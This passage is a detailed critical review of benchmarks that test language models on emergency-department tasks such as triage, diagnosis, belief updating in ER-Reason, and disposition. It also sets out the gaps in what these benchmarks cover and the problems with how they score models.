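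The largest study of real visits is *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which covers 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in California. The researchers used the care each patient went on to receive to work out which triage level the patient should have had. They judged 28.9% of the assigned levels too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough, for a total of 32.2% wrong.

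This method can count a nurse's decision as wrong because of things the nurse could not have known. The woman with chest pain, whom a nurse would probably put at level 2, would count as correctly triaged if she had blood tests and a CT scan and went to a ward. If she had collapsed and gone to the ICU within an hour of arriving, the same level 2 would count as a mistake. Sax and colleagues also counted only the more serious errors, such as assigning level 3 to a patient who needed no tests or treatment that use hospital resources. These errors occurred in about 8% of visits.

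Errors in the recorded levels limit what a score against them can mean. If 32% of the recorded levels are wrong, a model that always chose the right level would match the record only 68% of the time, and a model that scored higher would have to repeat some of the nurses' mistakes. In the California data, 61% of patients were at level 3, so a model must score above 61% to do better than a program that always answers "3". The stricter count of errors raises the 68% figure, but a difference of a few points between two models is still weak evidence of which is better at triage.

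*From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers on language processing for emergency care, only five of which dealt with triage. It found that most triage studies also ignore the size of an error, giving the same penalty for confusing level 1 with level 2 as for confusing it with level 5. AcuityBench partly avoids this by counting errors in each direction separately.

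Xie and colleagues score against what happened to the patient, which avoids the problem of wrong triage levels. By that standard, triage nurses do fairly well. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, combined 27 studies and estimated that the ESI identifies about 82% of the patients who soon die or go to the ICU. Sax and colleagues found 66%, using a broader definition of critical illness.

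### What is missing, and when it matters

Xie's benchmark and MC-BEC together cover more than half a million real visits, but neither requires a model to justify its forecast. Chen and colleagues write that clinicians must be able to understand a model's predictions, but none of their tests measures whether they can. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that physicians have difficulty seeing how the more accurate models reach their conclusions. The models are also not given emergency physicians' notes.

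*Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests small models on two sets of exam questions and two sets of research abstracts, but no emergency patients. The results show which models know more medicine, but little about how they would handle a patient in the ED.

The lack of reasons doesn't matter for some purposes. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* notes that hospitals have been developing and deploying models that predict admission because of their effect on patient flow. If 30 patients are in the ED at noon and their predicted chances of admission add up to 14, the bed manager should prepare about 14 beds and doesn't need to know why any one patient is likely to stay.

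The forecast has to come early enough to be useful. Şakiroğlu and Çolak warn that many studies let later laboratory results leak into predictions meant to be made on arrival, and they restrict their own model to information available before those results. MC-BEC's admission task has a similar drawback for planning, because the predictions behind its score of 0.87 use data from the whole visit, and doctors may already have asked for a bed before the visit ends.

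Bed planning also depends on calibration, which neither benchmark's main scores measure. If the model's risks were all a third too high, the manager would prepare 14 beds when about 10 or 11 were needed. A hospital would therefore have to check calibration on its own recent visits before relying on such a model.

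## How does ER-Reason test reasoning in the emergency department?

ER-Reason gives a model one new finding at a time about a real emergency patient and compares each change in the model's beliefs with the judgement of emergency physicians. It also scores the model's choice of triage level, diagnosis and disposition. In the revised 2026 version, the best of eight models matched the exact diagnosis code for 39.9% of visits. Models that reason at length before answering were no better than the others at updating their beliefs. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models' weakness lies in how they update beliefs as well as in what they know. But seven of the eight models did better when they received the evidence step by step than when they received it all at once, which weakens the support for this explanation.

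### The patients and their notes

The 25,174 notes come from 3,984 emergency visits by 3,437 patients between March 2022 and March 2024. Mehandru and colleagues don't name the hospital in their paper, but they identify it on the dataset's PhysioNet page as the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

ER-Reason includes adults aged 18 to 85 who had a recorded emergency diagnosis, an ED provider note and at least one discharge summary from an earlier hospital stay. The woman with chest pain would qualify because she has a discharge summary from her knee replacement, but a healthy person on a first visit to the hospital would not.

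This rule probably explains why the patients are so ill. About 58% of them were admitted, compared with 47% in Xie's benchmark and 37% in MC-BEC. Only 151 of the 3,970 visits with a recorded triage level were at ESI level 4 or 5.

The first version of ER-Reason, from 2025, also asked models to summarise the patient in one line and to propose a treatment plan. It included 72 explanations in which emergency physicians and residents (doctors in specialist training) described how they would approach a case. The 2026 paper reports no results for the summaries or treatment plans and tests reasoning with script concordance items instead. Its abstract still lists treatment selection among the stages covered, but the paper reports no scores for treatment.

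### What a script concordance test is

Bernard Charlin and others described the script concordance test in 2000 as a way to examine medical trainees. It is based on script theory, the idea that doctors store knowledge as networks ("scripts") linking illnesses to their features, and use each new fact to judge whether an illness has become more or less likely.

*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains that an item has three parts. For the woman with chest pain, it could read: "If you were thinking of a lung clot, and then you found that she had a knee replacement three weeks ago, this diagnosis would become..." The examinee answers on a five-point scale from −2 (very unlikely) to +2 (very likely), where 0 means the finding makes no difference.

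A panel of experienced doctors takes the test first, and each answer earns credit according to how many of them chose it, so a question has no single right answer. Suppose 15 of 18 panel members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. An examinee then gets 1 point for −2, 0.13 (2 ÷ 15) for −1, 0.07 for 0 and nothing for +1 or +2. Disagreement among experts would be a flaw in an ordinary exam question, but moderate disagreement is useful here because it makes a question better at telling experienced examinees from inexperienced ones.

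Fournier and colleagues recommend about 15 panel members for important exams and warn that scores become less reliable with fewer than ten. Current practice still follows this. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, a 2026 study of a training course, used 13 geriatricians who had no part in writing the items.

Scores on script concordance tests rise with training, which is evidence that the tests measure something real. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) gave a cancer radiotherapy test to 155 people. Students averaged 52, residents 71 and specialists 77.

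Liam McCoy and others applied the format to language models, using 750 questions from ten medical datasets. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025) compared four models with more than 1,500 students, residents and senior doctors. GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lowest, at 54.4%. The models equalled or beat students on several of the exams but fell short of senior residents and specialists. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that usually beat GPT-4o on other medical tests, scored 58.5%. According to a news report by ICT&Health, McCoy concluded that advanced models give too much weight to trivial details and often fail to revise their conclusions when the facts change.

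### How ER-Reason adapts the test

ER-Reason links several items into one case, so the model has to revise its list of diagnoses as evidence arrives, whereas McCoy's questions each test one hypothesis independently. Emergency physicians wrote the cases from 194 randomly chosen visits, using the complaint, the ED provider note and the final diagnosis. Each case has a one-line summary and a list of possible diagnoses, each with one finding.

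If the woman with chest pain were a case, the list might contain a heart attack, pneumonia, a tear in the aorta and a lung clot. The test could then run as follows:

1. The model learns that her heart tracing is normal apart from the fast rate, and scores what this does to the likelihood of a heart attack, perhaps −1. It gives a one-sentence reason and ranks all four diagnoses.
2. The model learns that her chest X-ray is clear and scores pneumonia. It then revises its previous ranking.
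3. The model learns that her pulses are equal in both arms and scores the tear in the aorta.
4. The model learns that a CT scan shows a clot, scores the lung clot, ranks the list for the last time and names its final diagnosis.

The 194 cases contain 787 such items. The paper describes five competing diagnoses per case, but its counts for each step show that only 78 cases have five, while 50 have four, 65 have three and one has two. A random guess would therefore be right about 26% of the time.

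The total of 2,555 physician annotations equals three per item plus one per case. The three are probably the score, the written reason and the ranking, since the released data contain these for every item. The total therefore counts entries, and the number of separate judgements is much smaller.

This design departs from the usual rules in two ways. First, it links items. Fournier and colleagues advise against this because a mistake on one item can affect the next. Mehandru and colleagues accept that risk because emergency doctors do reason in sequence, which seems reasonable. Second, the panel is small. Two physicians scored each item and a third settled disagreements, so each item has one reference score instead of the range of opinions an ordinary test would have.

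For each finding, the model scores only the diagnosis that the case writer attached to it. Slightly raised troponin, for example, fits both a heart attack and a large lung clot, but ER-Reason would score its effect on only one of them. Any effect on the other would appear only in the ranking. The pairing also tells the model which diagnosis each finding is relevant to, whereas a doctor has to work that out.

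### DxUpdate, DxTrajectory and FinalDx

DxUpdate measures how closely a model's scores agree with the physicians' scores using linearly weighted kappa, κ = 1 − Σ(w × O) ÷ Σ(w × E). O is how often each pair of scores occurred, E is how often it would occur by chance, and w is the distance between the two scores divided by 4. If the physicians scored +2, a model that scores +1 is penalized a quarter as much as one that scores −2.

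Suppose that five patients' first items are as follows.

| Diagnosis and finding | Physicians | Model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung clot; knee replacement three weeks ago | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Pneumonia; slight fever | +1 | +2 | 1 |
| Appendicitis; long-standing high blood pressure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart attack; normal first heart tracing | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Broken hip; walks without pain | −2 | −1 | 1 |

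The average distance is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 points. The distance expected by chance is the average over all 25 pairings of a physicians' score with a model score, which is 1.56 points. Dividing both distances by 4 would not change their ratio, so κ = 1 − 0.6 ÷ 1.56 = 0.62. If the model had scored the broken hip +2 instead of −1, reversing the physicians' judgement, κ would drop to 0.29. A model that answered 0 every time would get a κ of 0. Mehandru and colleagues calculate κ separately for each step and report the average.

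DxTrajectory is the Spearman rank correlation between two rankings of diagnoses, averaged over every step of every case. The correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. FinalDx is the same correlation at the last step only. The paper also reports how often the model ranked the right diagnosis first at the end.

A rank correlation treats every position alike. If the physicians rank the lung clot first and the heart attack second in a list of four, and the model swaps them, the correlation is 0.8. It is also 0.8 if the model swaps the two least likely diagnoses, which would hardly matter to the patient. In a list of three, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation further, to 0.5.

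### Results for triage, diagnosis and disposition

The table shows the percentage of visits in which the model's answer matched the record. The last row is the score a program would get by giving every patient the same answer.

| Model | Triage level | Diagnosis, exact code | Diagnosis, broad category | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 62.5 | 39.9 | 45.1 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2 | 37.7 | 43.3 | 64.8 |
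| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.1 | 34.8 | 40.7 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.4 | 29.6 | 31.7 | 68.7 |
| Phi-4 | 43.1 | 19.3 | 21.6 | 57.5 |
| Same answer for everyone | 55 (level 3) | – | – | About 58 (admit) |

For triage, the model receives only the patient's age, sex, race, main complaint and vital signs. The best model is about 8 points ahead of a program that always answers "level 3". Since nurses' recorded levels are often wrong, it is hard to say how much better a perfect model would do.

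Diagnosis was the hardest task. An exact match requires the same billing code, so "pneumonia, unspecified" and "bacterial pneumonia" count as different answers. The broad score, which groups the codes into 530 categories, is only 2 to 6 points higher for the models in the table, so most wrong answers were also in the wrong category. One possible reason is that emergency physicians often record a symptom, such as chest pain, when they have not found its cause, and a model that names a disease for such a patient gets no credit. Mehandru and colleagues describe the broad score as substantially higher and take this as a sign that the models are often in the right clinical area. GPT-5.2 Thinking's exact score rose to 44.2% when it was prompted to set out general principles before answering.

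Models also get a lot of help with these two tasks. For the diagnosis, they read the treating doctor's note up to the section on the final disposition. Mehandru and colleagues replace the name of the diagnosis with a placeholder, but other clues may survive, such as an abbreviation or a blood thinner that the doctor started. The placeholder could itself be a clue if the note rules out a heart attack and pneumonia by name, since the hidden diagnosis must then be something else. For the disposition, the prompt includes both the doctor's note and the emergency diagnosis. This is partly realistic, because doctors often know the diagnosis by then too, but the task doesn't show whether a model could judge without this help that someone is safe to go home.

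### Weaker results for less urgent patients

Mehandru and colleagues also tested whether a model gets several decisions right for the same patient. They compared 2,258 urgent patients who were admitted with 1,027 less urgent patients who went home. The eight models scored between 72% and 87% on the first group and between 9% and 52% on the second. They interpret this as overtriage, in which models assume the worst, as emergency physicians learn to do.

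The models probably lean towards admission, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. Everyone in the first group was admitted and everyone in the second went home, so a program that always answered "admit" would get every disposition right in the first group and wrong in the second. The analysis also leaves out the 434 patients at ESI levels 1 and 2 who went home. Their cases would best show whether a model can recognise that someone who looked very ill at triage is safe to leave.

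The percentages themselves are doubtful. The paper describes them as the share of patients for whom the disposition and the diagnosis category were both correct. GPT-5.2's 87.4% would then mean about 1,970 correct diagnosis categories in the first group alone, but in the main results it got only about 1,720 right among all 3,984 visits. The definition of a correct diagnosis must differ between the two analyses.

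### Results for belief updating

The next table covers the 194 script concordance cases. The last three columns give the percentage of cases in which the model chose the right final diagnosis from the list. "Reasons" are the physicians' one-sentence explanations of their scores, which Mehandru and colleagues added to the prompt in some experiments.

| Model | DxUpdate, no reasons | DxUpdate, with the reason for the current step | All evidence at once | Step by step | Step by step, with all reasons so far |
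|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.68 | 0.80 | 61.9 | 70.1 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 61.3 | 69.6 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.76 | 53.6 | 68.0 | 79.9 |
| o4-mini | 0.69 | 0.81 | 58.8 | 65.5 | 77.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking | 0.65 | 0.76 | 62.4 | 64.2 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 61.3 | 63.4 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 56.2 | 62.4 | 81.4 |
| Phi-4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 77.3 |

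Extended reasoning didn't help with updating. GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 were statistically indistinguishable on both DxUpdate and DxTrajectory, and Claude 4.5 Thinking ranked diagnoses slightly worse than the same model without extended reasoning. This agrees with McCoy's result for o1-preview.

This result conflicts with a 2026 study of 21 models, described in Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, in which reasoning models did significantly better. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the study used 29 standardised cases and that medical students marked the answers against a medical manual. Mehandru and colleagues wonder whether the advantage of reasoning models holds outside textbook problems. But they also note that they did not vary how long the models could reason, and longer reasoning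 may help little with a single small judgement about one finding.

Claude 4.5 Thinking also called a diagnosis more or less likely much more often than most other models. By the paper's count, it made 737 of these non-zero updates, compared with 418 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 354 for GPT-5.2. It was the least consistent model too, as its ranking moved in the same direction as its update 87% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-5.2. This kind of consistency is easier for a model that makes few non-zero updates, and it doesn't show that the updates were right.

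A correct score can also come from wrong reasoning. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, had medical students write down the thinking behind each answer and compared it with an expert panel's. Models tested on ER-Reason write a one-sentence reason for every score, which researchers could check the same way, but the benchmark doesn't grade these reasons.

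### Is updating really the weak point?

Mehandru and colleagues use an all-at-once condition to separate medical knowledge from reasoning. The model reads the summary, every finding and the list of diagnoses, then picks a diagnosis. If models knew enough medicine but were bad at revising their beliefs, they should do worse step by step than all at once. Seven of the eight models did better step by step, by 2 to 14 points.

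The prompts may explain part of this. In the all-at-once condition, models had to answer with only the name of the diagnosis. Step by step, they wrote an explanation and a full ranking after every finding, which gave them more room to reason. Each score also has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points either way, so most of the individual gaps could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign in the results that models lose accuracy when the evidence arrives in pieces. Models did worse in MIMIC-CDM when they had to work through a case, but there they also had to choose the tests, which they never do in ER-Reason.

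The paper's second argument is that errors build up, based on the fall in accuracy at later steps. Phi-4's accuracy drops from 68% at the first step to 44% at the fifth, and GPT-5.2's from 73% to 69%. But all 194 cases have a first step and only 78 have a fifth, and those 78 are harder to begin with because they have the longest lists of diagnoses. It is fairer to compare accuracy over the first three steps, which almost all the cases share. Over those steps, GPT-5.2 loses about 3 points, o4-mini almost nothing and Phi-4 nearly 14. Errors may well accumulate in the weaker models, but there is little evidence that they do in the stronger ones.

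### What the physicians' reasons add

Adding the physicians' reasons produced the largest gains. With all the reasons up to that point, every model chose the right final diagnosis in at least 77% of cases, and GPT-5.2 Thinking did so in 88%. Mehandru and colleagues see this as a sign that the models struggle to reason over a sequence of evidence, since the reasons contain no new facts about the patient.

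However, the reasons can contain the answer. One example in the paper explains that a lung clot doesn't usually cause abdominal tenderness, "making it the least likely diagnosis". A model can infer from this that the score should be negative and that the clot should rank last. The reasons also come from the same annotation that set the reference answers. Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons may help partly by pointing the model to the diagnosis that matters.

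Consistent with this explanation, adding the reasons from earlier steps improved every model's rankings but slightly lowered every model's DxUpdate score. Those reasons indicate how likely the other diagnoses are, which helps with the ranking but adds little to judging the new finding. A better experiment would remove the conclusions from the reasons, or use reasons from a physician who had not seen the reference scores.

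### How closely the physicians agreed

The two physicians gave exactly the same score for only 52.6% of items. Mehandru and colleagues note that this is close to the 54% Peter Brodeur and others found when physicians scored lists of diagnoses from real emergency notes. Their target is for a model to agree with physicians at least as well as physicians agree with each other.

No model met this target on the final ranking without help. The two physicians' rankings had a correlation of 0.77, and the models' correlations with the agreed reference ranged from 0.44 to 0.63. This is the paper's best evidence that the models fell short of emergency physicians.

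The paper gives no kappa between the physicians for the belief scores, which makes it hard to judge whether a DxUpdate of 0.69 is good, but a rough estimate is possible. If the physicians were never more than one point apart, and chance would put them 1.56 points apart, as in the worked example, their kappa would be 1 − 0.474 ÷ 1.56 = 0.70. Larger disagreements would lower it. The better models may therefore match the reference about as closely as one physician matches another.

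More physicians per case would help to settle this. AcuityBench has five, so Linzmayer and colleagues could test whether replacing one of them with a model would change the panel's verdict. In ER-Reason, a third physician resolves disagreements between the first two, which leaves one reference score. If the first two chose 0 and −1 and the third chose −1, a model that answered 0 is marked wrong, even though one of the first two physicians agreed with it.

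### Later results

The newest of the eight models in Mehandru and colleagues' main experiments dates from December 2025, and few other groups have published scores on ER-Reason. The dataset's contributors must review each study for which researchers want the data, a stricter rule than MIMIC's. This slows reuse but makes it less likely that models have trained on the cases, as they may have on published case reports.

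*MedGuideX* reports results for 19 models, but only on the diagnosis task, with 1,000 cases. A language model judges whether two diagnoses are equivalent, because ER-Reason's own scoring program could assign only about 30% of diagnoses to one of its broader categories. This method is more lenient than matching codes, but scores were still low. Kimi-K2.6 reached 34.4%, Claude Haiku 4.5 34.3% and GPT-5.0 33.7%. The MedGuideX model, a small one trained on clinical guidelines, rose from 25.7% to 28.7%, or 30 more correct diagnoses.

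The models' ranking on ER-Reason is surprising given their scores on other benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4 scored highest of the 19 models on MedQA (88.9%) and on MIMIC-CDM with full information (90.1%), but scored 24.0% on ER-Reason, below a general model small enough to run on one graphics card. Kimi-K2.6, which led on ER-Reason, was far behind GPT-5.0 and DeepSeek-V4 on MedCaseReasoning. The diagnosis task may partly measure how well a model guesses the label a UCSF doctor would write, which depends on local habit as well as medicine.

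The MedGuideX paper describes ER-Reason as a test of clinical reasoning in the emergency department, but the diagnosis task checks only the final answer. An "ER-Reason score" may therefore not include the 787 belief-updating items, which distinguish ER-Reason from the other benchmarks.

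## Which parts of emergency medicine remain untested?

Every stage of an emergency visit now has at least one benchmark, but for most stages the benchmarks score only a forecast or a final answer. They cover little of treatment and almost nothing of resuscitation, pregnancy or crowding. Scoring is also a problem in the stages that are well covered. Most benchmarks assume the treating doctor's decision was correct, and most penalize a missed heart attack no more than an unnecessary admission.

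### One visit, stage by stage

The woman with chest pain would go through triage, a first assessment, tests, treatment, reassessment and disposition. She would leave with a final diagnosis and might later return. Three projects from 2026 cover parts of this visit that the older benchmarks leave out.

At triage, a nurse asks questions before choosing an ESI level. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tests this skill with EHR2Dial-Triage, a set of 4,041 cases from MIMIC-IV-ED. The model starts with what the nurse would know, such as the complaint and first vital signs, and must ask a simulated patient for the rest. A checking program ties each fact the patient reveals to an entry in the record. In a second test, all models read the same finished conversation, predict the ESI level and explain it to the patient. The models that asked the best questions were not consistently the best at using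 the answers.

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers testing and diagnosis with EDBench-CP, a benchmark built from 9,302 patients with chest pain whom the Boston hospital admitted. The model sees the triage record and the patient's history, then orders examinations, ECGs, blood tests and scans at listed prices (a blood draw costs $45, for example). It can stop ordering at any point and writes its diagnosis as free text. The 94 most common diagnoses cover only half of the patients. The best of ten downloadable models was right in about half of the 400 cases used to test them.

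*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest on treatment. Its system, Decision2Care, worked through 546 emergency admissions across 12 diseases and chose drugs, including the dose, route and frequency.

The table shows where each benchmark fits, with its number of visits, patients or cases.

| Stage | Outcome (level 1) | Answer (level 2) | Belief changes (level 4) |
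|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Xie et al.: 441,437 | EHR2Dial-Triage: 4,041; ER-Reason: 3,970 | – |
| First assessment | – | MIMIC-CDM: 2,400 (only whether the model examines the patient) | ER-Reason: 194 |
| Choice of tests | – | EDBench-CP: 9,302 (mainly cost); MIMIC-CDM: 2,400; MIRA: 574 | – |
| Treatment | – | MIMIC-CDM: up to 2,400; MIRA: 574; Decision2Care: 546 | – |
| Reassessment | MC-BEC: part of 102,731 | – | ER-Reason: the same 194 |
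| Disposition | Xie et al.: 441,437; MC-BEC: 102,731 | ER-Reason: 3,984 | – |
| Final diagnosis | – | EDBench-CP: 9,302; ER-Reason: 3,984; MIMIC-CDM: 2,400; MIRA: 574 | – |
| Return visit | Xie et al.: 441,437; MC-BEC: 102,731 | – | – |

There is no column for level 3 because none of these benchmarks scores a model's reasons against a clinician's.

The benchmarks cover reassessment less well than the table suggests, because neither ER-Reason nor MC-BEC has a task on whether the patient is improving on treatment. The EDBench-CP results suggest that models need testing on this. In the heart attack cases that models got wrong, they typically looked at one troponin result when three were available. In 211 of 4,000 runs, a model requested an action the program could not perform, usually an ordinary part of emergency care such as waiting to repeat a measurement, calling a specialist or giving treatment.

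Srirag and colleagues surveyed 46 papers on language processing for the ED and found a similar imbalance, with 35 dealing with diagnosis and assessment. They class only 10 of the papers as native to the ED and 19 as adjacent to it, meaning that the methods could transfer to the ED but nobody has tested them there. They also criticise triage studies for using notes that contain information from later in the visit, which makes the models look more accurate than they would be at the front desk.

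### Treatment, doses and resuscitation

In Decision2Care, models choose treatments from lists of options, which is easier than writing an order from scratch. The benchmark covers 12 diseases, a small part of emergency medicine. All its patients were ill enough to be admitted, so it includes no one who needed only a painkiller and reassurance.

Drug benchmarks exist outside the ED. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) introduces DoseBench, which checks whether models approve unsafe doses of over-the-counter medicines or give a firm answer when they lack the facts to decide. The paper also lists benchmarks for drug interactions, dosing for poor kidney function, and medication safety in hospitals. There seems to be no equivalent for emergency dosing, such as giving a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, where the dose depends on the patient's weight and the drug is safe only within a few hours of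 the first symptoms.

Emergency doctors also have to refuse requests for care that isn't medically justified. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a simulated patient uses persuasion tactics to get such care from a model playing the doctor, and three language models judge whether that model gave in. The benchmark includes only unjustified requests, so a model that refused every request would do well.

Resuscitation is harder to turn into a benchmark because the patient's condition changes with each action, and a hospital record shows only what followed the actions the team took. The closest resource is *EgoEMS* (2025), a set of first-person recordings of simulated ambulance care, including cardiac arrest. It breaks the work into small steps, such as placing a particular electrode for a heart tracing. This could help train an assistant that reminds a crew of the next step, but it doesn't test the decisions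 of a doctor running a resuscitation in hospital. Procedures such as putting in a breathing tube seem to have no language-model benchmark either.

### Children and pregnant patients

ER-Reason and Xie's benchmark include only adults. The largest study of children, *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026), covers 228,104 visits to two children's hospitals in northern California. GPT-5-mini read extracts from two children's notes at a time and judged which child had the more urgent ESI level. It was right 73% of the time, ranging from 96% when the levels were 1 and 5 to 61% when they were 1 and 2.

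The model was biased towards picking the younger child. When a baby was sicker than a teenager, it chose correctly in 89% of pairs, but when the teenager was sicker it did so in only 52%, which is about chance. A benchmark that includes only adults would not reveal this bias. Other researchers cannot repeat the test with a newer model because the university doesn't allow public release of the notes.

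*Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians?* (2025) presents a broader benchmark from Shanghai that tests medical knowledge, changing cases, and safety and ethics. It covers pediatrics in general, so it doesn't fill the gap in testing for emergency care.

Pregnancy has even less coverage. It changes which diseases are likely, which scans are advisable and which drugs are safe. A young woman with lower abdominal pain may have an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. Ectopic pregnancy is not among the diseases in MIMIC-CDM, MIRA or Decision2Care. ER-Reason's dispositions include the labor and delivery unit, so it may contain some pregnant patients, but Mehandru and colleagues don't report results for them separately in the main analysis.

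### Other countries and other languages

All the benchmarks in the table use records from Boston, Stanford or San Francisco. Other countries have produced large studies but few reusable benchmarks. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best model's agreement with the physicians' triage levels was moderate (weighted kappa of 0.47).

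Even this study gives little evidence of how models handle Greek, because the researchers translated the records into English before testing and asked only for the name of the referral clinic in Greek. The translation also seems to have caused a problem. The English prompt lists "Pathology" as a clinic but not internal medicine, while the results refer to internal medicine and not pathology. The Greek word for internal medicine resembles "pathology", so a model that took the prompt literally might have avoided the most suitable clinic for many patients.

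Of the papers surveyed by Srirag and colleagues, 32 use English, 13 use Chinese, and only three use German, Spanish or other languages. The survey attributes the imbalance largely to the public MIMIC datasets. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test in Chinese, with 50 invented written cases, some containing misleading clues. It includes recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its small set of cases covers only urological emergencies, leaving most emergency care in Chinese untested.

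Medical practice also differs between countries. Wu and colleagues had four emergency physicians in Hangzhou, China, work through translated EDBench-CP cases. The tests the physicians ordered typically cost $613 per patient, compared with $105 for the cheapest model. The researchers attribute this to defensive medicine, or ordering extra tests to guard against blame. A benchmark that scored test choices against records from Hangzhou would therefore reward different behaviour from one that used records from Boston.

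The gap is probably widest for hospitals with few resources. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau et al., 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 locally written cases. It is a good example to follow, but its cases are from primary care. A doctor in an emergency room without a CT scanner has to make different decisions about the woman with chest pain, and none of the benchmarks in the table scores how well a model makes them.

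### Several patients and too few beds

Emergency physicians look after many patients at once, but benchmarks present them one at a time. Narang and colleagues come closest to testing this by having a model compare two children. They argue that the purpose of triage is to rank patients against each other, and that ESI levels are a rough substitute because nurses cannot rank a whole waiting room by hand. But their model makes only a single comparison, which does not account for harm to the child who waits.

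Crowding can change which decision is right. If three patients could use a monitored bed and only one is free, doctors may not be able to do what is best for each patient. Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that ER-Reason does not account for beds, staffing or local rules. In 2025, Wang and colleagues wrote that no benchmark combined realistic ED tasks with severe resource limits, and this still appears to be true of benchmarks for language models.

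Operations researchers simulate whole emergency departments. *Do Machine Learning-Guided Proactive Full Capacity Protocols Mitigate Emergency Department Overcrowding?* (2026) uses a simulation to evaluate whether hospital-wide measures, triggered with the help of machine learning, reduce crowding. A similar simulation could test a language model by giving it a stream of arrivals and a fixed number of beds and nurses, then measuring how long the sickest patients wait.

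### What a nurse sees and hears

Benchmarks built from records can't include signs that experienced staff notice but nobody writes down, such as a patient being grey and sweating or too breathless to finish a sentence. This omission matters especially for small children, who can't describe their symptoms. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, a study of pediatric triage, notes that staff rely largely on caregivers' reports and their own observations.

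For *TriageSim*, Srirag, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) generated about 800 triage conversations, with matching audio, from records and teaching cases. Models agreed only modestly with the triage levels, whether they received the text, a speech recogniser's transcript or the sound itself. The audio can test whether a model copes with hesitant speech, but the synthetic voices can't carry signs of illness that the record never captured.

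Video may be more useful. In a 2024 study by Ip and others, adding short videos of patients at triage to the usual data improved predictions of admission. It was the only one of the survey's 46 papers to collect its data during live care. Video benchmarks will be slow to appear because video of a patient's face is much harder to anonymise than a table of vital signs.

### When the recorded decision was wrong

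If a doctor had diagnosed the woman with a strained muscle and sent her home, a model that suspected a clot and recommended admitting her would lose marks for both diagnosis and disposition, because its answers are scored against the record.

Recorded dispositions, diagnoses and treatments are therefore open to the same doubt as recorded triage levels. Reviewers judged that Decision2Care's drug orders followed guidelines more often than the patients' documented first-day care did. Some of those orders would have counted as mistakes if they had been scored against the documented drugs.

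EDBench-CP uses the diagnosis at discharge, which benefits from days of further tests. Wu and colleagues warn that even this can contain errors.

Scoring a model against a different reference may change the verdict. Narang and colleagues also scored GPT-5-mini on predicting which children were later admitted, spent longer in intensive care or died within 30 days. The nurses' ESI levels predicted admission better than the model did (91% against 85%), but the model did at least as well on intensive care and death. Admission depends partly on each hospital's habits, so the admission result is not necessarily the more important one.

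Another option is to have specialists judge each patient separately. Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026), in *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, did this in an Istanbul emergency department, comparing nurses and two chatbots with pediatric specialists. Doing the same for hundreds of thousands of visits would be too expensive. It would be cheaper to review only suspicious records, such as those of patients who went home and returned seriously ill within 72 hours. Xie's benchmark already identifies the return visits.

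### Errors that cost more than others

Suppose 100 patients come in with chest pain. Ten are having a heart attack and need admission, and the other 90 can safely go home. The last column counts an unnecessary admission as 1 unit of harm and sending home a patient with a heart attack as 20.

| | Heart attacks sent home | Unnecessary admissions | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 5 | 92% | 3 × 20 + 5 = 65 |
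| Model B | 1 | 19 | 80% | 1 × 20 + 19 = 39 |
| Send everyone home | 10 | 0 | 90% | 10 × 20 = 200 |
| Admit everyone | 0 | 90 | 10% | 90 |

Model A is the most accurate, and sending everyone home is more accurate than using Model B. But if errors are weighted by harm, with a missed heart attack counted as 20 times as bad as an unnecessary admission, Model B is best and sending everyone home is worst. The figure of 20 is invented, but Model B is better than Model A whenever a missed heart attack is more than seven times as bad as an unnecessary admission.

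Real models differ in the same way. In the Greek study, Qwen 3 correctly identified about 79% of the patients whom doctors admitted but 57% of those they sent home. GPT-5 Instant correctly identified fewer than 25% of the admitted patients and about 85% of those sent home. A single accuracy score would not show that the two models err in opposite directions.

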